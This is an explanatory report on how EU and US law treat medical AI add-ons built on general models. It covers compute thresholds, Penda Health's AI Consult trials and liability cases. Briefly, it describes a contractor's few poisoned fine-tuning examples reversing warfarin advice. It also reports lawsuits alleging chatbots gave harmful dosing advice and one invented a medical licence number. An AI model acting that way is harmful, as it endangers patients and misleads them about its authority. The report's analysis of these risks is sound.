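N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes in training. The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 gives 14 trillion training tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model, so

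C ≈ 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

A third of this is about 7.6 × 10²³. Suppose the company fine-tunes the model on 200,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. This takes

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹

The threshold is about 47,000 times higher. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens matters. The company would need about 4.7 trillion tokens, a third of 14 trillion, to reach the threshold.

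The inputs are approximate. The 14 trillion tokens exclude Google's later medical training, which would raise the threshold, but the model card does not give its size. The company may also train on its examples several times, but even ten passes would leave its training thousands of times below the threshold.

A developer who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it can use a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The lower threshold would apply to MedGemma, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about four times MedGemma's total. For a 27-billion-parameter model, that threshold corresponds to training on about 206 billion tokens, some 2,000 times more than the company uses.

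For the larger version of MedGemma 2, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this version uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token. A developer would therefore need about 1.5 trillion tokens to reach the fallback threshold.

Almost no medical add-on will exceed the threshold. If one did, the Commission would require the company to document only the modification and the new training data. The Commission wanted to let most developers build on existing models without taking on the original provider's duties.

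### Is computing power a fair measure?

Training compute is a poor measure of medical danger. A careless contractor could add 200 examples, of 500 tokens each, in which the model tells patients on warfarin that St John's wort is safe. Training on them would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, one part in 47 million of the threshold, but could reverse the adviser's answer to that question. A standing instruction can also reverse the answer, without any training.

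The computing-power threshold can also miss changes in ability. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that computing power is only an indication. Google's medical training raised the MedQA score by almost 13 percentage points. If an outside company had achieved this with far less than a third of the original computing power, it could reasonably have claimed a significant change in capabilities, even though the modification would have fallen below the indicative threshold.

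The guideline is easier to defend because its purpose is to determine who documents the model. That documentation, such as a copyright policy or training summary, would not have revealed the warfarin error. The company remains responsible for the adviser as a high-risk system and as a medical device, however little computing power it used, and must test the adviser's answers under both laws. A developer can also easily estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas a test based on medical effects would require everyone who modifies a model to first examine its behaviour across all of medicine.

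The guideline works less well when a company publishes a fine-tuned model and leaves others to build the product. The company is below the threshold, so it does not have to document its changes as a model provider, and it sells no high-risk system. A developer who then builds a hospital adviser on the modified weights may get Google's documentation for the original model but nothing about the 200 bad examples. Article 25's written agreement should help, because it covers anyone who supplies an AI model for a high-risk system, but it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The Commission could fix this sooner by asking everyone who publishes a modified medical model to describe their training data and tests.

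### Planned changes and substantial modifications

A downloaded model changes only when the developer changes it, so its faults remain until then. In July 2025 Google corrected an error that had slightly weakened the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma's performance on tasks combining text and images. Developers who had downloaded the model in May had to install the corrected version themselves, and those who had fine-tuned the old one probably had to repeat the training.

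The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. A change that the provider planned, tested and documented in advance is therefore not a substantial modification. MDCG 2025-6 applies this rule to medical devices. The rule resembles FDA's change control plans, except that the Act builds it into the definition. A separate provision expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, but the definition also excludes planned changes to other systems.

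Under device law, the test is whether a change is significant. The manufacturer must inform its notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and for the riskiest devices the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance. People in the industry call these "significant changes", although the Medical Device Regulation uses that phrase mainly in its transitional rules for older devices. The Regulation does not yet generally exempt planned changes, but its proposed revision would add such an exemption.

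A change can therefore pass one test and fail the other:

| Change to the adviser | AI Act | Device law today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on a new edition of a guideline, planned in the first assessment | Not a substantial modification | May still need the notified body's review |
| Unplanned move from MedGemma 1 to MedGemma 2 | Probably a substantial modification | Probably a significant change |
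| Opening the adviser to patients without having planned it | A substantial modification, because the purpose changes | A new intended purpose, which needs a new assessment |

Planning a move to a future base model is as difficult under the Act as under FDA's rules, and the Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that the AI Office is developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibilities are divided between suppliers and providers. Until the guidelines are published, the company should agree the wording of its plan with the notified body before applying for certification.

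### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, such as recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act, to those that are high-risk because of product law, including medical devices.

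The later date therefore applies to the adviser, with one possible exception. The Act also lists software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so if the company sold the adviser for that purpose too, the adviser would be high-risk on both grounds. Under the Omnibus, such a product follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the Omnibus does not specify which date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one, December 2027.

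Products already on sale get a further concession. The high-risk rules will apply to an adviser launched before 2 August 2028 only if the company significantly changes its design after that date. The concession also covers later copies of the same product. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether public hospitals count as public authorities, which matters a great deal in countries where most hospitals are public.

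This concession gives companies a reason to launch by July 2028 and then leave the base model alone. A company with downloaded weights could do so for years, but one using a hosted model would have to replace it when the vendor retired it, and the replacement would probably bring its product under the Act. The concession discourages updates to language models, including some that would make the advice safer, though it is reasonable for an X-ray machine whose design seldom changes.

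Notified bodies already designated under device law can assess high-risk AI systems under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, about six months before the device rules begin. The Omnibus created a list of codes for the types of AI that each body may assess, including one for generative systems. The company should ask early whether its notified body intends to apply for that code, because changing notified bodies during certification could take longer than those six months.

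### One law or two?

Manufacturers wanted to avoid being subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's first annex (IPN, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*). Devices would then have been regulated mainly under device law, with only a few of the AI Act's provisions applying directly. The final text moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and regretted that medical devices had not received one.

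The case against double regulation is that device law already imposes most of the same duties. A manufacturer must manage risks, prove safety and performance, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. If the adviser recommends St John's wort to a patient on warfarin, it already fails under device law. The AI Act adds its own definitions, dates and test for changes, and small companies have the fewest staff to deal with them. It is also hard to see why the AI Act should regulate surgical robots directly but not industrial robots.

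In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council defend the Act by pointing to risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. They consider its requirements complementary to product law. Companies also avoid some duplicate work, because one procedure under device law covers both sets of requirements and they can combine the documentation and quality systems. Small companies can use a simplified documentation form that notified bodies must accept.

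The Omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit specific AI Act duties where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying the AI Act and product law together by 1 August 2027. The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, but the final scope of the duties will not be clear until about a year before they begin.

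In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the overlap between the AI Act and device law to be settled mainly through the revision of device law, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device rules the primary framework. If the proposal passes in that form before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to the adviser.

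For add-on developers, the best argument for keeping the AI Act is that Article 25 requires the vendor of a base model to agree in writing to provide what the manufacturer needs. Device law makes the manufacturer responsible for the base model but gives it little power to obtain information from the vendor. Moving devices to Section B would remove the Article 25 requirement unless legislators wrote it into device law. For machinery, the Omnibus instructs the Commission to carry over the Act's requirements on risk, data, quality systems, logs and monitoring, but not Article 25. If legislators copied that list for medical devices, Google would still have to give the company general documentation under Article 53, but it would no longer have to agree to any help specific to the adviser.

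## Penda Health: a clinic group that built its own add-on

A hospital that buys a treatment adviser depends on the company that built it, which in turn depends on the vendor of the base model. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, removed the first dependency by building its own add-on, AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during the visit. Penda is both the add-on developer and the deploying clinic, and OpenAI is the model vendor.

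Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and treats everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure. Penda first tried to support these officers with fixed decision trees in the record system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trees, together with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that could comment on any visit when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice.

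### How AI Consult checks a visit

The second version, from January 2025, runs without the clinician pressing a button. Whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and clicks elsewhere, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

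The grading comes entirely from standing instructions in Penda's prompt, which summarises local guidelines, describes the clinics and gives examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red alert. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. Clinicians stop reading alerts when they see too many, so Penda loosened that threshold. Penda can easily switch to another model because it did not fine-tune this one.

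NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool helped. A clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She told NPR that about half of the tool's recommendations are helpful and the rest are rarely wrong.

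### The 2025 study with OpenAI

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits to 57 clinicians who had it with visits to 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, when Penda began actively coaching clinicians to use the tool.

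| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance. In that month, clinicians with the tool resolved hardly more red alerts than clinicians without it, whose notes the tool graded without showing them the results. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. By the end, about 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% without it.

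Coaching probably explains much of this improvement, but the study cannot isolate its effect. Penda also made the tool faster and revised its prompts during the first month, and clinicians had more time to get used to it.

The reductions are relative, and errors were very common even with the tool. Korom and colleagues calculate that it prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Even when the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, the physicians found an error about a third of the time, so a clinician who took green as approval would often have been wrong.

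These error rates also depend heavily on who did the rating. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. The raters also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care. The large reduction in history-taking errors fits this explanation, since raters could not distinguish a question the clinician asked but did not write down from one never asked.

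Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients. Its safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they included two deaths that the tool's alerts might have helped prevent. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, early in the rollout, when the software did not display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

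OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Both organisations had a stake in the result, though the raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits the influence of these interests.

### The randomised trial

A later trial provides better evidence on whether patients benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, but did not help design or analyze the trial.

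The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. They found treatment failure in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which leaves out that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment is reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, but a result that changes direction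 after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a small improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some officers in its control group may have recently used the tool and kept habits learned from it. That would make the tool look less useful than it is.

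The notes did improve again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the physicians were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But neither correct antibiotic use nor the treatment of high blood pressure differed clearly between the groups. The trial should count for more than the 2025 study because it followed nearly all its patients and measured what happened to them. Together, the two studies suggest that AI Consult improves what clinicians write and probably some of what they decide, but any short-term benefit to patients is likely to be small.

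The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, and the physicians thought the officers' response was justified in 28%. Officers at Penda more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice, so automation bias does not seem to have been the main problem.

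The exact model version is unclear, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the trial. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patient on 22 April. Either the date is wrong or the model changed during the trial. A misprint seems more likely, because OpenAI released a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2024.

### Would it be an in-house device in Europe?

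Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. A European regulator would probably disagree. If a Portuguese clinic group built the same tool, the tool would be a medical device because it recommends tests and treatments for particular patients. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation would put it in Class IIa or higher, so the group would normally need a notified body to assess it. But Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the Regulation, including the requirement for a CE mark.

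MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains the conditions. The right-hand column below applies them to the Portuguese group.

| Condition | Would the tool meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Only one legal entity makes and uses the device | Probably, if all the clinics belong to the same entity |
| No equivalent CE-marked device meets the specific needs of the target patients | Doubtful |
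| The device meets the Regulation's safety and performance requirements | Possibly, but a hosted model makes this harder to show |
| The institution has a suitable quality system and documents the device's design, manufacture and performance | Possibly, with considerable work |
| The institution publishes a declaration about the device and answers the authorities' questions | Yes |
| The institution reviews experience with the device and corrects problems | Yes, if it monitors alerts as Penda does |
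| The institution does not make the device on an industrial scale | Probably, though the Regulation does not define the term |

Using an outside model does not seem to rule out the exemption. MDCG counts building a device from another type of product as manufacturing, and GPT-4o with a medical prompt fits that description. MDCG also allows remote use of in-house software, as long as the institution does not make it available to another legal entity. Sending notes to OpenAI's servers raises privacy questions but does not make the device available to OpenAI.

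The institution's limited control over GPT-4o is a harder problem, because it must describe how it makes the device and keep that description up to date, but it cannot inspect the model's weights or training. It could treat the model as a bought-in component, use a fixed version and test the finished tool. MDCG's January 2023 guidance does not discuss hosted models, so the group should ask its national authority before relying on the exemption. Member states can also restrict particular kinds of in-house device.

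The condition about equivalent products may be even harder to meet. Prof. Valmed has a CE mark and covers every specialty. The clinic group could argue that the two products are not equivalent because Prof. Valmed answers questions, whereas AI Consult finds problems that nobody asked about. Penda's experience with its button supports this argument. But the condition concerns the needs of a patient group, which MDCG defines as people who share a disease, condition or characteristic, and everyone who visits the group's clinics fits that definition poorly. The clinic group would have a much better case if its tool were for children with a disease that no certified product covers.

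The group also could not justify AI Consult on cost alone, even though it runs at about four US cents per patient, because MDCG excludes devices that an institution makes purely for financial reasons. If an equivalent certified product appeared later, the group would have to start moving to it.

The exemption is also of little use for advice to patients, because MDCG excludes medical apps that patients can use outside the institution. A hospital could perhaps use the exemption to build a warfarin adviser for its own doctors, but not one that patients consult at home.

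### When the clinic becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, a clinic that uses a purchased tool is only a deployer. The Portuguese group would be a provider from the first day, even if it sold nothing, because the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who builds a system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use.

The practical effect depends on the in-house exemption. MDCG (2025) lists in-house devices as not high-risk under Article 6(1), because no notified body assesses them. If the group did not meet the exemption's conditions, it would need a notified body and the tool would become high-risk. From August 2028, the group would then have a provider's full duties as well as a manufacturer's. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that an in-house device would also be high-risk if a notified body did assess it. An in-house tool for triaging emergency patients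 could be high-risk even without that assessment, because the Act lists that use separately.

### Hospitals' own software in the United States

American law has no close equivalent of Article 5(5). AI Consult advises professionals, but some of its red alerts concern emergencies, which FDA's exclusion for decision support does not cover. FDA could therefore treat at least the emergency alerts as a device.

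An American clinic would then probably rely on an exemption for practitioners. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register with FDA, and only those who must register have to seek 510(k) clearance. FDA has applied this exemption to software in its policy on mobile medical apps, which gives the example of a doctor who writes an app that records patients' heart signals. The doctor can give the app to patients or let colleagues in the same group practice use it without becoming a manufacturer, but becomes one by promoting it for general use by other doctors.

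It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large hospital system whose IT department writes the software. FDA seems to have left most such software alone, but it has no general policy of exempting hospitals. Since 2000 it has treated hospitals that reprocess single-use devices as manufacturers.

For decades, FDA generally did not enforce device requirements against tests that a laboratory designed and used itself. It adopted a rule in 2024 to end this policy, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, reasoning that such tests are professional services, not devices. A hospital could make the same argument about software that only its own doctors use. The argument would be weaker for software, because Congress has listed the kinds of medical software that are not devices, which implies that other kinds can be.

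A hospital's obligations also depend on whether it shares the software, and with whom. FDA's registration rules do not count transfers between hospitals with the same parent company as commercial distribution. The position is less clear if a hospital gives the software to an unrelated clinic for free, but promoting it to outside doctors would make the hospital a manufacturer under FDA's app example. A hospital that sells a device needs the same authorisation as any other company.

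Penda offers outsiders demonstration copies of AI Consult and is willing to negotiate commercial licences. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Under EU rules, a single licence to another clinic group would end the in-house exemption for Penda's own clinics too, because MDCG does not allow an in-house device to be used outside the legal entity at any point in its life.

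Sharing only the prompt might be different. Korom and colleagues published Penda's prompts in full. MDCG does not count a written procedure for making a device as a device itself, and institutions may share such procedures. A published prompt resembles one, but another clinic could paste the prompt into its own software and have most of the product.

### How much freedom should clinics have?

Penda's experience is a good argument for letting clinics adapt these tools. Penda's staff knew which tests their clinics could not perform and removed requests for them from the advice. While helping clinicians use the tool, they also found that some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when an alert was of little use. A manufacturer in another country would have struggled to find either problem. Even after this work, clinicians asked for the advice to follow Kenyan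 guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks more closely.

The case against is that few clinics can test as well as Penda, and even Penda's early tests were limited. Before building the current version, its quality team reviewed 100 responses from the first one, could score 99 of them, and found none of those harmful. In the later trial, the physicians judged 1.1% of red-alert advice to be clearly unsafe and inappropriate. The two figures concern different versions and kinds of output, but a review of 99 responses would have about a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that common. A small practice might not be able to review even 99 responses, and it would have to repeat the review whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

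Penda also had a data team, a record system vendor willing to rewrite software, and support from OpenAI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* warns that the findings still need evaluation in richer countries, where care is already better. A European clinic that copied the tool could therefore do all of Penda's work for a smaller benefit. If its version harmed a patient, the clinic would have no separate add-on developer to share the blame.

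A sensible compromise would let clinics change local details, such as the list of available drugs, within limits that a manufacturer has tested. Clinics that want to build the whole tool should first have to run it silently on real visits, as Penda did for its comparison group, and have clinicians review the alerts the same day. Same-day review matters because a silent test can detect a patient in danger, as it did with the young adult who had chest pain.

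## Garcia v. Character Technologies: who pays in the United States

When a clinic, unlike Penda, uses another company's add-on, an injured patient has to work out whether to sue the clinic, the developer or the model vendor. Device law is little help because it governs whether a company may sell a product and does not compensate people the product injures. In the United States, compensation comes mostly from state tort law, the rules on when one party must pay for harm to another.

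No American court appears to have decided a case about a medical add-on to a general AI model. The closest guide is Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's death and a nonmedical chatbot app. The judge had to consider whether the app was a product and whether a company that had allegedly supplied its underlying technology could also be liable.

### The claims against Character.AI and Google

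In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters. He became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and he also talked to one presented as a licensed therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the *Game of Thrones* chatbot.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), allowed all her claims to proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

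Judge Anne Conway was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

### Product or ideas?

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took reasonable care. The rule applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products, and they have rejected claims that a video game inspired a killing. However, a Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by a man who claimed that its design had distracted the Lyft driver who hit him.

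Judge Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content.

The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage, which leaves the argument open for later cases. The order does not discuss Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, although *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, states that the ruling rejected a defence under that law.

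Separating an app from its ideas is harder for a medical add-on, because patients are usually injured by the advice itself. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is information, like an error in a book. In 1991 a federal appeals court, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its guide to mushrooms. But the court distinguished the guide from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be like the charts.

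An add-on that recommends a dose looks more like the chart, while one that searches the literature looks more like the book. After *Garcia*, a careful lawyer for a patient would base the claim on a design choice, such as the lack of a drug interaction check, rather than on the text the add-on produced.

### Why Google stayed in the case

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, an early language model, at Google. According to the complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to found Character Technologies. Google later sold cloud computing services to the start-up. In August 2024 it licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

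Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Florida courts follow a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, a supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the part into the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

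The judge accepted part of Google's defence, agreeing that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the start-up's model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. If true, this would be substantial participation. The judge contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing seats with a car company was not enough to make a seat manufacturer responsible for the car.

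The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. As evidence of knowledge, Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of such models. She also alleged that Google had assisted Character Technologies by tailoring its services to the company.

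Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer called the ruling on components historic. Goldman is more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, and thinks the heartbreaking facts and new technology confused the judge.

Most vendors sell the same model to everyone on standard terms, so they are much less involved with their medical customers than Google allegedly was with Character Technologies. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, technical advice about a component is not, by itself, substantial participation, so the advice OpenAI gave Penda would probably not be enough. A vendor whose engineers helped fine-tune a model for one company's dosing tool would face a greater risk of liability. The rule therefore gives vendors a reason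 to avoid working closely with medical developers, even though those developers need their help to build safe products.

### The settlement and the suits that followed

A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before the case reached a jury, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

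The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove that the app was defective, that it caused the death, and that Google had supplied part of it. Nobody established any of these claims. It also interpreted Florida law, and one district judge's decision does not bind other judges. In practice, the ruling affects bargaining, because a defendant that cannot get a claim dismissed has to hand over internal documents and face a possible trial.

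Later courts have added little on these questions. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as extending reasoning that courts had already applied to social media. In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge ordered the coordination of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve, mostly about psychological harm and suicide, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a related case about a killing and suicide, but that ruling concerned overlap with the state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

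Three lawsuits filed in 2026 are about medical advice. In May, the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI over advice on drug doses and combinations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI over a blood clot in his lungs that nearly killed him. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder and repeatedly reassured him about symptoms including dizziness and groin tenderness. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

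The third suit, filed in October, concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died of a seizure. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She had been sending the chatbot more than 1,500 messages a week, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*.

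Causation will be difficult to prove in all three cases. ArentFox Schiff cites an Oxford study in which chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers supplied the full details, but people using the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. OpenAI could argue that users leave out important symptoms, and the plaintiffs could answer that a well-designed product would ask about them.

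These suits will not settle who pays for a faulty add-on, because OpenAI made both the model and the product that people used. They could still affect add-on developers. Winters wants the court to order the destruction of GPT-4o, or at least to stop OpenAI from offering it. Penda built AI Consult on that model, so a ruling about a consumer chatbot could leave unrelated medical products without their base model.

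The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. In May, Pennsylvania made a similar accusation against Character Technologies, alleging that a chatbot had invented a licence number. Developers who write "You are an experienced physician" in their standing instructions should make sure the product does not present itself to patients as a physician.

### One bleed with three possible causes

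Suppose a clinic uses an add-on that reads a doctor's notes and recommends a warfarin dose. The add-on runs on a hosted model. It has no FDA authorisation because its developer believes it meets the exclusion for decision support software. A 75-year-old patient who takes 5 milligrams a day starts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that considerably increases warfarin's effect. The add-on recommends 5 milligrams and a blood test in four weeks, when it should recommend a lower dose and a test within days. The doctor approves the recommendation, and ten days later the patient is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

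The patient's lawyer would consider six rules, whose details vary by state:

| Rule | Main target | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Anyone involved | The defendant failed to take reasonable care |
| Design defect | The developer | The design was unreasonably dangerous; many states also require proof of a safer alternative |
| Failure to warn | The developer | A warning about a known or knowable risk was missing and would have prevented the injury |
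| Component parts | The vendor | The model was defective, or the vendor substantially participated in a harmful integration |
| Learned intermediary | A defence for the developer | An adequate warning to the doctor satisfies the duty to warn the patient |
| Malpractice | The doctor and clinic | Care fell below the professional standard |

The patient must also prove that the failure caused the bleed. Most courts do not apply strict liability to clinics, because they regard clinics as service providers rather than sellers of the devices they use.

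Whatever the cause, the patient's record would show only that a doctor approved 5 milligrams. To find out why the add-on recommended that dose, the lawyer would need logs of the model version, the retrieved documents and the clinic's settings. If nobody kept those logs, the doctor would be the easiest person to blame.

### The vendor changed the model without notice

In the first version, the add-on called the model by a name that the vendor could reassign, and the vendor reassigned it to a new version of the model. The old model had reliably picked out new medicines from the notes, but its replacement missed the antibiotic.

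The negligence claim against the developer is strong because the developer let an untested model advise on doses. Keeping the model on an unchanging version, or using a separate program to check the medicine list, would have been a safer design. The failure-to-warn claim is weaker because, although the developer should have told the clinic that the model could change, the patient would have to show that this warning would have led the doctor to check the dose more carefully. If the developer gave no warning, it can't use the learned intermediary rule.

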